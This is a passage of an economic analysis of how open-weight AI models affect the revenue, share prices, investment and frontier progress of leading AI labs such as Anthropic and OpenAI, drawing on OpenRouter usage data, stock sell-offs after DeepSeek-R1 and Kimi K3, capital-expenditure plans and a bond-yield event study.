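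Demirer and colleagues' main estimate of how usage responds to price compares companies that host the same open-weight model. This holds the model's quality fixed, but OpenRouter automatically sends some requests to cheaper hosts, so part of the response comes from its software rather than customers' choices. The researchers did not measure how many customers would leave a closed model if an open-weight one became cheaper.

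Two other studies compare different models. *State of AI* (2026) fits a line through the prices and usage of models on OpenRouter without adjusting for quality. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) adjusts for capability, speed and other features, using weekly data from February 2024 to May 2026.

| What the study compares | Extra use with a 10% lower price | Source |
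|---|---|---|
| Hosts of the same open-weight model | about 11% | Demirer and colleagues |
| Models, adjusted for capability and other features | about 7% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Models, without adjustment | 0.5% to 0.7% | *State of AI* |

The last figure is so low partly because better models usually cost more. When a customer pays ten times as much for a stronger model, it looks as though price doesn't matter.

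Zhang and colleagues estimate that a 90% lower price multiplies a model's share of tokens by about five, but that being 0.6 standard deviations less capable cancels that advantage. Old models lost share at a speed that implies their rivals improved by roughly 1.2 standard deviations a year. On these figures, a 90% discount makes up for being about six months behind, which is close to the recent lag of open-weight models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The calculation is rough. If expensive models have advantages that benchmarks miss, the estimate understates how much customers care about price, and the discount would make up for a longer lag.

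How much a lag matters also depends on the task. Programming accounts for about half of OpenRouter's use, and programmers choose models near the frontier, while customers use much weaker ones for translation and role-play. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2025) reported that programming made up 60% of Anthropic's use on OpenRouter in November 2025, while role-play made up 80% of DeepSeek's. Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model loses half its share of programming in nine weeks and half its share of role-play in seven months, while its share of translation doesn't shrink.

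Customers often pay little for the tasks that open-weight models win most easily. In late 2025 they paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens for translation, compared with $1.40 for search engine optimization. Legal work averaged only $0.16 even though mistakes in it can be expensive, so the cost of mistakes alone doesn't explain the differences in price.

### Open-weight models gained ground in 2026

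In the week of April 13, 2026, open-weight models had 48.4% of the tokens on OpenRouter and 15.3% of the spending, according to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026). That revenue share is more than three times what Nagle and Yue had found a year earlier. In a later snapshot in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, Tunguz put open-weight models at 69.1% of tokens, though he counted only models he could identify as open or closed.

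The loss to closed developers was probably larger by April 2026. In the 2025 calculation, customers would have spent $1.24 to $1.84 on closed models for each dollar they spent on open-weight ones. If that ratio still held, closed developers would have earned 22% to 33% more on OpenRouter without open-weight competition. The true figure could be lower, because some customers would have bought fewer tokens at the higher price.

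Even a loss of that size is small compared with the market's growth. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenRouter's revenue grows about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year on sale. At that rate, revenue grows 33% in about six weeks. When a market grows twelvefold, sellers whose share falls from 96% to 85% still earn more than ten times as much as before.

A frontier model's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks of its launch period and falls by 96% within a year. About four-fifths of the lost share goes to newer models from other developers, and most of the rest goes to the developer's own newer models. The other developers' models include both closed and open-weight ones, so these figures don't measure how much of the loss is due to open-weight competition.

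Closed developers have rarely responded to open-weight competition by cutting the prices of models already on sale. In early 2025, DeepSeek charged roughly a tenth of what established models cost, but Zhang and colleagues found that the established models' list prices barely moved over the next eight weeks. The price of a given level of capability has still fallen by 71% a year, because new models offer more for the money. Competition therefore affects the leading labs mainly by reducing demand for their older models, so they must keep releasing better ones to hold on to their revenue.

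### What OpenRouter misses

Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handled only about 0.3% to 1% of the market in 2025. Many of its customers are young companies that build apps. Its data mostly exclude large companies with negotiated contracts and people who use ChatGPT or Claude through a subscription. The data also don't cover open-weight models that companies run on their own machines.

OpenRouter's figures leave out a lot of open-weight use. Fireworks, one of the companies that host open-weight models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That is twice the volume OpenAI was selling to developers at the end of March. It is also at least 280 trillion tokens a week, more than the 164 trillion that passed through all of OpenRouter in October.

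However, token counts are a poor measure of revenue. The average open-weight price on OpenRouter in the summer of 2025 was $0.23 per million tokens. At that price, Fireworks' 40 trillion tokens a day would bring in about $3.4 billion a year. Anthropic was earning about 19 times as much. Fireworks' actual prices may be quite different, because newer models can cost more and hosts charge less for text that a model has already processed.

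OpenRouter's data also leaves out whatever its customers buy elsewhere. A company might have a contract with Anthropic for most of its work and use OpenRouter only to try cheap models. It would appear in the data as an open-weight customer even if its spending on Claude was rising.

Azure's data do follow whole companies, at least within Microsoft's service. In mid-2025, more than half of the companies used a single model in a given month, and most of the rest did over 90% of their work with one model. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most companies using several models were experimenting with the others rather than dividing their work among them. But almost all the widely used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI, so we can learn little from these figures about how companies choose between open-weight and closed models.

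### Anthropic's sales

A loss of customers should be easier to see at Anthropic than at the other leading labs. About 85% of its revenue comes from businesses, according to the investment firm InterCapital, whereas OpenAI depends mostly on consumers. Businesses can calculate how much a cheaper model would save them, and many buy access in a form that lets them switch.

Some customers were unhappy with their bills in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that one company had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. Matt Rogers, who runs the household-appliance company Mill, called the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating".

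Anthropic's revenue kept rising. InterCapital puts its annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $1 billion at the end of 2024, $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in late May 2026. Cloutier and colleagues put it above $65 billion in August. They also thought that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, unlike DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, were good enough for many of the coding tasks behind that growth.

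Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% from the previous quarter. Growth had been faster before, and it slowed in the quarter when Kimi K3 was released, so competition from open-weight models may have played a part. Mowshowitz instead points to OpenAI's strong GPT-6 Astra and users' dislike of several Claude Opus models, and he mentions claims that demand is weaker in the summer. Quarterly totals aren't enough to determine whether, or how much, each factor contributed.

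Figures on existing customers are more informative. Net revenue retention compares what last year's customers spend now with what they spent then, including those who left. Anthropic's was about 900% in September 2026, according to Sacra, a company that researches private businesses. The same customers were spending around nine times as much as a year earlier, so large numbers of them can't have moved most of their work elsewhere. They may still have given open-weight models some new work that would otherwise have gone to Claude.

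The revenue is also concentrated. About 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 over the year supplied 74% of it, and the five largest supplied about a quarter in the first nine months of 2026. Revenue could therefore change noticeably if a few large customers switched.

According to Mowshowitz's summary of Anthropic's filing to sell shares, the company says it will lose to rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. SemiAnalysis expected Anthropic to spend its profits on new models that would extend its lead over both closed and open-weight competitors.

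### Why both kinds of model grew

The best-supported explanation is that customers pay for the strongest model when the work is hard and use cheaper ones for the rest. This fits the difference between programming and role-play, and the large gap between open-weight models' share of tokens and their share of spending. It implies that open-weight models threaten the leaders' revenue most on tasks where an older level of capability is good enough.

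Switching costs explain less on OpenRouter, where changing models is easy and customers abandon old ones within months, though even there a customer may have spent months adjusting its instructions to suit one model. They matter more for large companies. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that companies have built Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, so deeply into their software-release and compliance systems that leaving would require replacing more than the model. Nagle and Yue add that some companies avoid open-weight models because of misunderstandings, such as the belief that using one exposes their data to competitors.

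Growth in total demand lets both open-weight models and the leading labs gain, but open-weight models may still be taking sales the labs would otherwise have made. OpenRouter's volume rose from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. With growth like that, a lab could lose 25% of its potential sales and still report record revenue every quarter.

A shortage of chips could hide the loss of customers to open-weight models altogether. If a lab can already sell all the computing capacity it has, a customer who leaves makes room for another, and revenue stays the same. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion and thinks the company will need more. That is consistent with a shortage, though it could also reflect plans for future growth.

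As PitchBook (2026) explains in a later note, generating each token requires reading the whole model from high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce. Companies that host open-weight models need this memory too, so they could raise the leading labs' costs by competing for chips, even if they take none of the labs' customers.

### How to tell displacement from market growth

Settling this question would require comparing how spending on closed models changes at companies that start using an open-weight model and at similar companies that don't. The comparison is necessary because almost everyone's spending is rising. Suppose a company's Claude bill rises from $1 million to $1.5 million a month after it adopts Kimi K3, while similar companies' bills rise from $1 million to $2 million. Anthropic earns more from the company than before, but $500,000 a month less than it would have without Kimi K3.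 If the company's bill also rises to $2 million, Kimi K3 is doing work that would not have gone to Claude.

Even this comparison could be misleading, because the companies that try cheaper models may be the ones whose bills are rising fastest. A fairer test would compare companies whose use of cheaper models differs for a reason unrelated to their bills, such as whether they banned Chinese models long before Kimi K3 came out.

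Demirer and colleagues tracked use of the most popular models on OpenRouter for 20 days before and after each of six major releases. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, and use of other companies' models hardly changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok Code Fast 1 attracted heavy use without a visible drop in use of any leading competitor.

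All six releases were closed models, but those two were like open-weight models in that they were cheap and less capable than the frontier. They seem to have expanded the market, at least at first. Twenty days is too short to detect switching by companies that spend months testing a replacement, and a model that attracts new users in its first weeks may later draw existing users away from its rivals.

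Prices could give an earlier public sign. Demirer and colleagues found that closed developers changed the price of a given model in only 1.8% of the weeks they studied, compared with 5.5% for hosts of open-weight models. If the leading labs began cutting prices on existing models soon after strong open-weight releases, while they had chips to spare, that would be good evidence that they were losing customers they wanted to keep.

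## What happened to AI investment after DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3?

The releases of two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, helped set off falls in American technology shares. After each release, the largest cloud companies spent more on data centers than before. The releases are useful tests of whether followers reduce investment at the frontier, because the companies doing most of the spending did not control the timing. The tests are imperfect because many other things were also moving AI shares, especially in 2026.

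### The fall in share prices

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. The market reacted on January 27, when shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 17%, cutting its market value by $589 billion. According to The Edge Singapore, this was the largest one-day loss by a company in US stock-market history. The previous record, about $279 billion, was also Nvidia's.

The Philadelphia semiconductor index, which tracks 30 large chipmakers, fell 9.2% that day, ThePrint reported. Microsoft and Alphabet, both large buyers of chips, fell 2.1% and 4.2%. Investors therefore seem to have worried mostly that labs would need fewer chips, since R1 had reportedly taken so little compute to train. Microsoft, which backs OpenAI, would probably have fallen further if investors had expected cheap open-weight models to ruin the sellers of closed ones, though its many other businesses may also have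 limited its losses.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 (early July 17 in China). On Friday, July 17, Nvidia fell 2.21% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index fell 1.4%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks slide as semiconductors slip into technical bear market* (2026). Shares fell further in Asia, where TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, lost 7% and the Japanese investment company SoftBank lost 9%, according to Fortune (2026).

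Chinese media put the total loss at $470 billion in 72 hours. The state broadcaster CCTV's finance channel, 央视财经, gave this figure in *KimiK3发布让华尔街蒸发4700亿美元华尔街硅谷惊叹中国AI崛起速度* (2026), but 深蓝财经's *90后清华天才，干崩了美股* (2026) had given it 11 days earlier without a source or method. That earlier article came out on Monday, July 20, about half an hour before the New York market opened, so the figure can include only one full day of American trading after the announcement. A loss of that size is plausible, but nobody can check it without knowing which companies it covers.

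Investors' concern may have shifted from demand for chips in January 2025 to the labs' profits in July 2026. Nvidia fell about an eighth as much the second time, while SoftBank fell by about the same amount both times (8.3% and 9%). Fortune notes that many investors treat SoftBank as a stand-in for OpenAI, whose shares the public could not buy. This evidence is thin, because SoftBank owned much else and Japanese shares in general fell about 4% on July 17.

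### Other reasons for the July sell-off

AI shares were already falling before K3. On July 16 the Nasdaq Composite lost 1.47%, slightly more than it lost the next day. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as chip stocks sink on AI spending concerns* (2026) linked the broader retreat in technology shares to reports that Alphabet had delayed its Gemini 3.5 Pro model. According to AP's *AI stocks keep falling, while oil prices keep climbing* (2026), chip stocks had been under pressure for weeks because investors thought prices had risen too far and doubted that AI would earn enough to sustain such high demand for chips.

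Some of the largest falls in Asia also had local causes. Asia Times reports that TSMC had forecast a gross margin of 65% to 67% for the third quarter, below the 70% the market expected. South Korea's central bank raised interest rates on July 16, which led lenders to demand repayment from investors who had bought shares with borrowed money.

About a week later, US-listed chipmakers had almost recovered their July 16 losses, but they then fell again. *Wall Street's favorite bet comes undone as chips whipsaw market* (Vlastelica, 2026) reported that the chip index ended July down 21%, its worst month since October 2008. Even after an 8.3% rally in the last two days, the index was 23% below its June record. It must have been about 29% below before the rally, compared with 20% on the day after K3's announcement.

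Vlastelica lists open-weight models as one cause of the July slump, alongside growing competition, doubts about how long cloud companies could keep spending so much, and investors selling shares that had doubled or more. Nvidia and Broadcom, however, rose over the month. Axios' *Investors cool on red-hot chip stocks* (2026) notes that most of the falling stocks were still up for the year. The memory maker Sandisk fell 36% from early June to late July but was still up nearly 300% since January.

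Larger sell-offs in 2026 had nothing to do with open-weight models. Reuters' *US listed chipmakers' slump erases $1.3 trillion in stock market value* (2026) described a one-day fall in June that followed a weak report from Broadcom. In November, investors feared that the Democrats' success in the midterm elections would slow data center construction and worried about how companies would pay for it, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

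| Date | Main reported trigger | Nvidia's fall | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 27, 2025 | DeepSeek | 17% | $589 billion (Nvidia alone) |
| June 5, 2026 | Broadcom's weak report | 6% | $1.3 trillion (US-traded chipmakers) |
| July 17, 2026 | Kimi K3, among others | 2.2% | $470 billion (American AI shares, method unpublished) |
| November 5, 2026 | Election result and doubts about financing | 9% | over $2 trillion (Nasdaq 100, before the close) |

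The losses cover different groups of companies, so Nvidia's percentage fall is the better comparison. By that measure, the reaction to K3 was the smallest of the four. AI shares are so volatile that a 2% fall on the day after a release is weak evidence of the release's effect.

### Z.ai lost more than the American companies

The clearest loser from K3 was another open-weight developer, Z.ai, which trades in Hong Kong as Zhipu. Its shares fell 28.49% on July 17, according to 虎嗅网's *智谱股价单日暴跌28.5% 市值蒸发超2000亿港元* (2026), and another 19.56% the following Monday, according to 杨's *314亿配售后七天浮亏44%*. Together, the two falls cut its market value by about 42%, or more than HK$300 billion ($38 billion). MiniMax fell 16% on July 17.

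K3 cost $2.30 per million tokens for input and output combined, a record high for a Chinese model and more than twice the $0.90 that Z.ai charged for GLM-5.2, according to The Standard's *Moonshots Kimi K3 debut seen as AIs next DeepSeek Moment*. Investors in Z.ai were therefore probably reacting to a better model rather than a cheaper one. Both companies sold to developers who wanted help with long programming tasks.

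K3 explains only part of Z.ai's decline. The shares peaked at HK$2,980 earlier in the summer and had dropped to about HK$1,548 when K3 came out. They closed at HK$890.50 on July 20, so more than two-thirds of the fall from the peak came before K3. Early investors had become free to sell their shares in early July, and on July 13 the company had sold new shares worth HK$31.4 billion at HK$1,588 each. Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026) reported a price of HK$1,097 on June 12, slightly below the closing price on the first day of the K3 sell-off.

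A fall of this size makes it more expensive for a company to raise money by selling shares, so a strong open-weight model can weaken other followers as well as the leaders. The damage to Z.ai was not immediate. It had just raised about $4 billion, and by September it had released GLM-5.3, a much stronger model than GLM-5.2.

### Spending on data centers

Share prices affect the pace of frontier AI only if they change what companies do. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta pay for much of the computing power that AI labs use, and they increased their capital expenditure after R1. They spent $246 billion in 2024, and within weeks of the R1 sell-off they were planning to spend more than $320 billion in 2025, an increase of 30%.

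They then exceeded those plans. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that the four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. That growth rate implies they spent about $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025, over 40% more than the $80 billion quarterly average needed to reach $320 billion.

Fitzgerald also tracks what the companies said they would spend in 2026, shown here in billions of dollars:

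| Date of plan | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 200 | 175–185 | 115–135 | at least 140 (estimate) | at least 640 |
| July 2026 | 220 | 195–205 | 130–145 | 175 | 720–745 |
| October 2026 | 220 | 195–205 | 135–145 | 170 | 720–740 |

Much of the rise in planned spending between January and July may have come before K3, so it may not reflect companies' confidence after the release. Companies also update their plans in April, three months before K3, and Fitzgerald's comparison skips that update. The size of the rise is also uncertain because the January figure for Microsoft is an estimate. The other three companies raised their plans by about $50 billion, or 10%.

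The July figures do show that the companies did not cut back. Amazon and Microsoft reaffirmed their plans in the last week of July, about two weeks after K3, according to Vlastelica. Two weeks is little time to rethink a year's construction, so the changes between July and October are more informative. The top of the total range fell by $5 billion, and the bottom stayed the same. Microsoft lowered its figure because other companies were late in delivering capacity to it, not because it had lost confidence. Meta raised the low end of its range.

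The companies mostly cited customer demand as their reason for spending more. Amazon said its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and that it expected to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. Alphabet also expects a significant increase in spending. Meta said its Muse model takes a lot of compute to run. It expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, but it did not lower its spending plans.

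Companies probably spent some of the extra money on higher chip prices rather than more computing power. Memory was scarce in 2026, and the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix reported a sixfold rise in quarterly profit in late July, according to Axios. One investor told Vlastelica that chipmakers' profit margins were far outside historical norms.

### What could be hidden in rising totals

Data centers take years to plan and build, so spending in one quarter mostly reflects earlier decisions. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. The purchase commitments equal more than four years of capital expenditure at the 2026 rate, though they also cover energy and goods for resale. If Alphabet had decided to build less because of K3, the effect might not appear in its accounts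 until 2027 or later.

Spending might also have grown faster without the two shocks. If it had doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026 instead of rising 84%, the four companies would have spent about $228 billion in that quarter, $18 billion more than they did. That difference is larger than Anthropic's revenue for the same quarter, but no one could detect it from the published totals.

Cloud companies also use their data centers to run open-weight models for customers. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so hosting it takes a lot of memory. Stanley Tang, a fund manager quoted in *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026), thought the popularity of such models was unlikely to reduce overall demand because it could speed up the spread of AI agents. His argument is related to the Jevons paradox. Spending on data centers could therefore keep rising while leading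 labs received a smaller share of it.

Capital expenditure also includes things unrelated to AI models. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter, including $51.1 billion (about 65%) on its cloud business. Only part of that cloud spending supports training frontier models, and the companies don't publish how much.

Future shocks may have more effect because the companies have less spare cash. The four companies' combined free cash flow, which is what remains after running costs and capital expenditure, was $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. A company that pays for data centers out of its own earnings can ignore nervous investors for some time, but one that has to borrow needs to satisfy lenders, who may ask whether a cheap model will reduce what the data centers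 earn.

Lenders were already asking for higher returns by November. The cost of insuring against a default by CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reached a record on the day of the November sell-off. The bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could threaten about 30% of the data-center capacity that the United States was expected to add in 2028. Such pauses would have a political cause, and their effect on investment would be far larger than any yet found from an open-weight release.

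### Money for the labs

Fundraising by OpenAI and Anthropic is a closer measure of investment in frontier training than data-center spending, because these labs pay for the training themselves. Neither had trouble raising money after R1. In March 2025 Anthropic announced a $3.5 billion round at a valuation of $61.5 billion. At the end of that month OpenAI announced that it would raise up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, nearly double the $157 billion of October 2024.

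After K3, Tony Sycamore, an analyst at the trading company IG, said estimates of the two labs' combined value had fallen by $314 billion. Both labs were still private, so the drop was in what people thought their shares might sell for, and no investor had taken money out. Four months later, Anthropic raised $81 billion in its record public offering, weeks after the larger November sell-off.

Successful funding rounds show that investors were still willing to pay for frontier training, but not what price they would have paid if R1 and K3 had never appeared. A lab that sells $10 billion of shares at a $300 billion valuation gives up 3.3% of the company, compared with 2.5% at $400 billion. Competition from open-weight models could lower a lab's valuation in this way without stopping it from raising money. The labs' revenue was also growing so fast that it could have outweighed a fall in investors'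 confidence.

Professional investors disagreed about what K3 meant. Mark Malek of Siebert Financial said that each free model close to the frontier weakened the assumption that AI spending would pay off. Malik Ahmed Khan of the research firm Morningstar called the fall in Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft shares "misplaced" because he did not expect American businesses to adopt Chinese open-weight models to save money. Khan's claim is too strong, since prominent American developers were already building products on such models. Liu (2026), in *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?*, found that analysts treated K3 as a test of the case for heavy American spending but still expected demand for compute to keep rising.

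Moonshot's annualized revenue was $300 million in June 2026, and its daily sales rose at least sixfold after K3 came out, according to *唐杰杨植麟师徒对决* (任, 2026). If the increase lasted, its revenue would be around $1.8 billion a year, less than 3% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in August. Moonshot's sales are only part of the money at stake, because they leave out what customers paid other companies to host K3 and what they saved by running it themselves.

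Investors also put money into the followers. When K3 came out, DeepSeek had just raised 51 billion yuan (about $7 billion) in its first outside funding round. Moonshot raised more than $700 million in February 2026 and about $2 billion in May. Within days of K3's release, Moonshot was reported to be preparing to list in Hong Kong at a target valuation of $30 billion. Including Z.ai's share sale and about $2 billion for MiniMax, the four companies raised roughly $16 billion, a fifth of what Anthropic raised in one offering.

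This new money may matter more to the pace of frontier AI than the brief fall in Nvidia's shares. A successful release helps a trailing lab raise funds for its next model, which could bring it closer to the leaders and increase the pressure on them. But $16 billion split among four labs is far too little to close the gap in compute.

### Bond yields around model releases

R1 and K3 are only two cases, and people remember them because the market reacted dramatically. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, by Columbia University economist Björkegren (2026), avoids this problem by looking at 47 releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 open-weight and 24 closed. The paper measures what happened to the yields on US government bonds, called Treasuries. A bond's yield is the annual return an investor gets by buying it at today's price, so yields rise when bond prices fall.

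In theory, long-term interest rates reflect what investors expect from AI. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect AI to kill everyone. If either belief spread, people would save less, and borrowers would have to offer higher inflation-adjusted interest rates. A model release that made either outcome seem more likely should therefore raise long-term yields.

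The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested this in 2025 and found that long-term yields instead fell around major releases, almost all of them closed models. The movements around releases in 2023 and 2024 added up to a fall of 1.5 percentage points, compared with an average yield of around 4.25%. If changes in expected economic growth were the cause, investors must have cut their forecasts of annual consumption growth by 0.6 to 3 percentage points, which would be a strange response to better AI.

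Björkegren repeated their analysis with many more open-weight models, including those from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. The simplest version of the method calculates the median change in yield from 15 trading days before each release to 15 trading days after. The window starts early because news of a model may leak. Yields fell by about 10 basis points (0.10 percentage points) around closed releases and rose by about 10 around open-weight ones. Across all 47 releases, the change was close to zero.

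The releases came so close together that their windows overlap. Each window covers 31 trading days, so an average day in the period falls into about two of them. Björkegren therefore also used a regression, which in simplified form is:

change in yield on day t = μ + Σ α(s) + Σ β(s) + ε

Here μ is the average daily trend. Each open-weight release whose window includes day t adds an effect α(s), where s is the number of trading days since that release, and each closed release adds an effect β(s). Everything else that moved the market is in ε. Suppose Meta releases an open-weight model on a Monday and OpenAI releases a closed one that Friday. The next Monday is day 5 for Meta's model and day 1 for OpenAI's, so the regression models that day's movement as α(5) + β(1) + μ + ε. Adding up the daily effects gives the total change after 15 days.

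| Change in 30-year yields, in basis points | Closed releases | Open-weight releases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Treasuries | −13 to −18 | +11 to +15 | 27 to 30 |
| Inflation-protected Treasuries | −7 to −10 | +7 to +9 | 15 to 18 |

The gap was smaller for inflation-protected bonds, which suggests that much of the movement came from changes in expected inflation. Yields on one-year bonds hardly moved, and corporate bonds with terms above three years moved much like Treasuries.

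The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of release is stronger than the evidence for a rise around open-weight ones. If releases had no effect, a difference as large as the one for ordinary Treasuries would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, while a rise as large as the one around open-weight models would occur 4% to 8% of the time. Björkegren also repeated the analysis 5,000 times with randomly chosen dates. When measured by median changes, the rise around open-weight releases mostly fell within the range that covered 90% of the random results. The difference remained when Björkegren left out individual releases or changed the length of the window, but it was smaller for five-day windows, and some of the reduced samples were too small to be conclusive.

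Openness may not be what moved yields, because open-weight models also tend to be weaker and more often come from China. Björkegren checked these explanations by grouping the releases in other ways. Neither a model's score nor its distance from the frontier consistently explained the movements, and the effect of Chinese open-weight models was not clearly different from that of others.

The results have several possible explanations, and Björkegren doesn't choose between them. Open-weight models let many more companies build their own AI systems, and if those companies borrow to do so, interest rates rise. In that case, open-weight releases would increase investment across the economy rather than in frontier training. Alternatively, investors may expect faster growth, or a greater danger of catastrophe, when a capable model is available to everyone. Figures on how much companies borrowed after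 each release would help to test the borrowing explanation.

The third possibility is that the releases did not move yields at all. The estimates measure the effect of AI only if release dates are unrelated to other news that moves bonds, such as inflation figures or central-bank decisions. The timing gives some reason to doubt that the releases caused the change. Yields began to drift about seven trading days before a release and were stable afterward, so if the release was the cause, most of the change would have to come from leaks. But one betting market on GPT-5's release date began to move only a few days beforehand.

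The size of the effects is also hard to believe. If each of the 24 closed releases lowered 30-year yields by 13 to 18 basis points, together they lowered them by 3.1 to 4.3 percentage points relative to the trend, which is most or all of the average yield that Andrews and Farboodi started from. The open-weight releases would have had to cancel nearly all of that drop, by chance, in less than three years.

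Even if the effects are real, they are too small to change AI companies' budgets directly. A company that borrows $100 billion pays an extra $100 million a year when its interest rate rises by 10 basis points. The four largest cloud companies were planning to spend more than 7,000 times that extra interest in 2026.

Björkegren's results for shares are more directly comparable with the R1 and K3 sell-offs, although the sample ends before K3 and has no Moonshot models. In 2023 and 2024, shares in Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon did worse around open-weight releases than around closed ones. When Björkegren added the 2025 releases, including R1, Alphabet and Amazon shares did slightly better around open-weight releases, and the difference disappeared for the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Many of these differences were not statistically significant, so they are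 not reliable evidence that open-weight releases usually hurt the companies that pay for frontier AI.

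## Have new labs made the frontier move faster?

Among the labs that began training general-purpose models after OpenAI and Google, only Anthropic has held the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Other newcomers could still speed up the frontier by pushing the leaders to hurry, or slow it by taking researchers, chips and money that the leaders would have used better. New labs' models can be open or closed. xAI entered with closed models and a huge amount of compute, while DeepSeek entered with open-weight models and very little compute.

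### Who has held the record

Eighteen models in turn had the highest ECI score in Epoch AI's data between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and June 2026. OpenAI made 13 of them, Anthropic three and Google two. OpenAI held the record for about 86% of the days before Claude Fable 5 came out, Anthropic for 10% and Google for 3%. Fable 5 gave Anthropic its first lead since Claude 3.5 Sonnet two years earlier, and ProPakistani reported that it was ahead by one point.

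Deleting Anthropic's models from the list gives a rough idea of how much the company directly raised the record. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, and OpenAI took the record back 40 days later. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o by 1.2 points and led for 84 days. Without those two models, the record would have been about 0.1 points lower on an average day before Fable 5, which is less than a week of progress. Fable 5.2 made a bigger difference, raising the record by five points in November 2026, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched it on the ECI within ten days (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*). If Anthropic has sped up the frontier much, it has probably been by making OpenAI and Google move faster or by finding approaches that they copied.

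Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, though its data list Google DeepMind as both American and British. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI used much the same method as it did for the lag of open-weight models, but treated scores within one point as equal. The longest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

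Those data end in December 2025, when no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3 from April. Kimi K2.5 passed it a month later. By the same method, Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind when Moonshot announced it in July 2026, which is close to the smallest gap in the earlier data.

### How the newcomers compare

The table uses ECI scores from September 2026. Most of the compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates.

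| Lab | Founded | First model within five points of the record | Points below the record, mid-August 2026 | Training compute of one model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 0 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 7 | 4 × 10²⁴ (R1) |
| Mistral AI | 2023 | Mistral Large 2, July 2024 | 20 | no estimate |
| xAI | 2023 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 6 | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) |
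| Moonshot | 2023 | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 5 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ (Kimi K2 Thinking) |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | none | no model | no estimate |
| Thinking Machines | 2025 | none | 12 | about 1.1 × 10²⁵ (Inkling) |

Five points of progress took about ten months before September 2024 and about four months afterward, so the early entrants met an easier standard.

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, took about three years to set a record, then went almost two years without setting another. Cloutier and colleagues say that while OpenAI and Google competed on reasoning tests, Anthropic made Claude the default tool for automated coding instead of competing for the top of the leaderboards. Most of its revenue growth came during those two years, so a newcomer can become a serious commercial rival without leading on general capability.

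xAI bought its way close to the frontier. Even Grok 3, its earlier model, took an estimated five times as much training compute as GPT-5. Grok 4 came within 0.6 points of the record about two years after the company's founding, but GPT-5 pulled ahead a month later. xAI is now part of SpaceX, and Grok 4.6 was still six points behind in August 2026.

xAI does better when people vote. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centered AI, reports ratings from a site where users compare two models' answers. In March 2026 Anthropic's rating was 1,503, xAI's 1,495, Google's 1,494 and OpenAI's 1,481. On the standard chess formula, which turns a difference of d points into a winning chance of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), voters would prefer Anthropic's model to xAI's only 51% of the time. They would prefer it to DeepSeek's, rated 1,424, about 61% of the time. Ordinary users' votes separate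 the labs much less than hard benchmarks do.

Meta had more money than any startup, and its results have been uneven. Llama 3.1 405B was one point below the record in July 2024, but Llama 4 Maverick was almost 12 below it in April 2025. That summer, Meta restarted its effort under a new lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Its first model, Muse Spark, was six points below the record in April 2026, and Muse Spark 1.2 was seven below in August. Meta had cut the gap about in half in a year and then roughly kept pace with the record.

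Mistral fell behind and has not recovered. Mistral Medium 3.5, released in April 2026, scored about the same as OpenAI's o1, released 16 months earlier, although a medium-sized model may not show the best the company can do.

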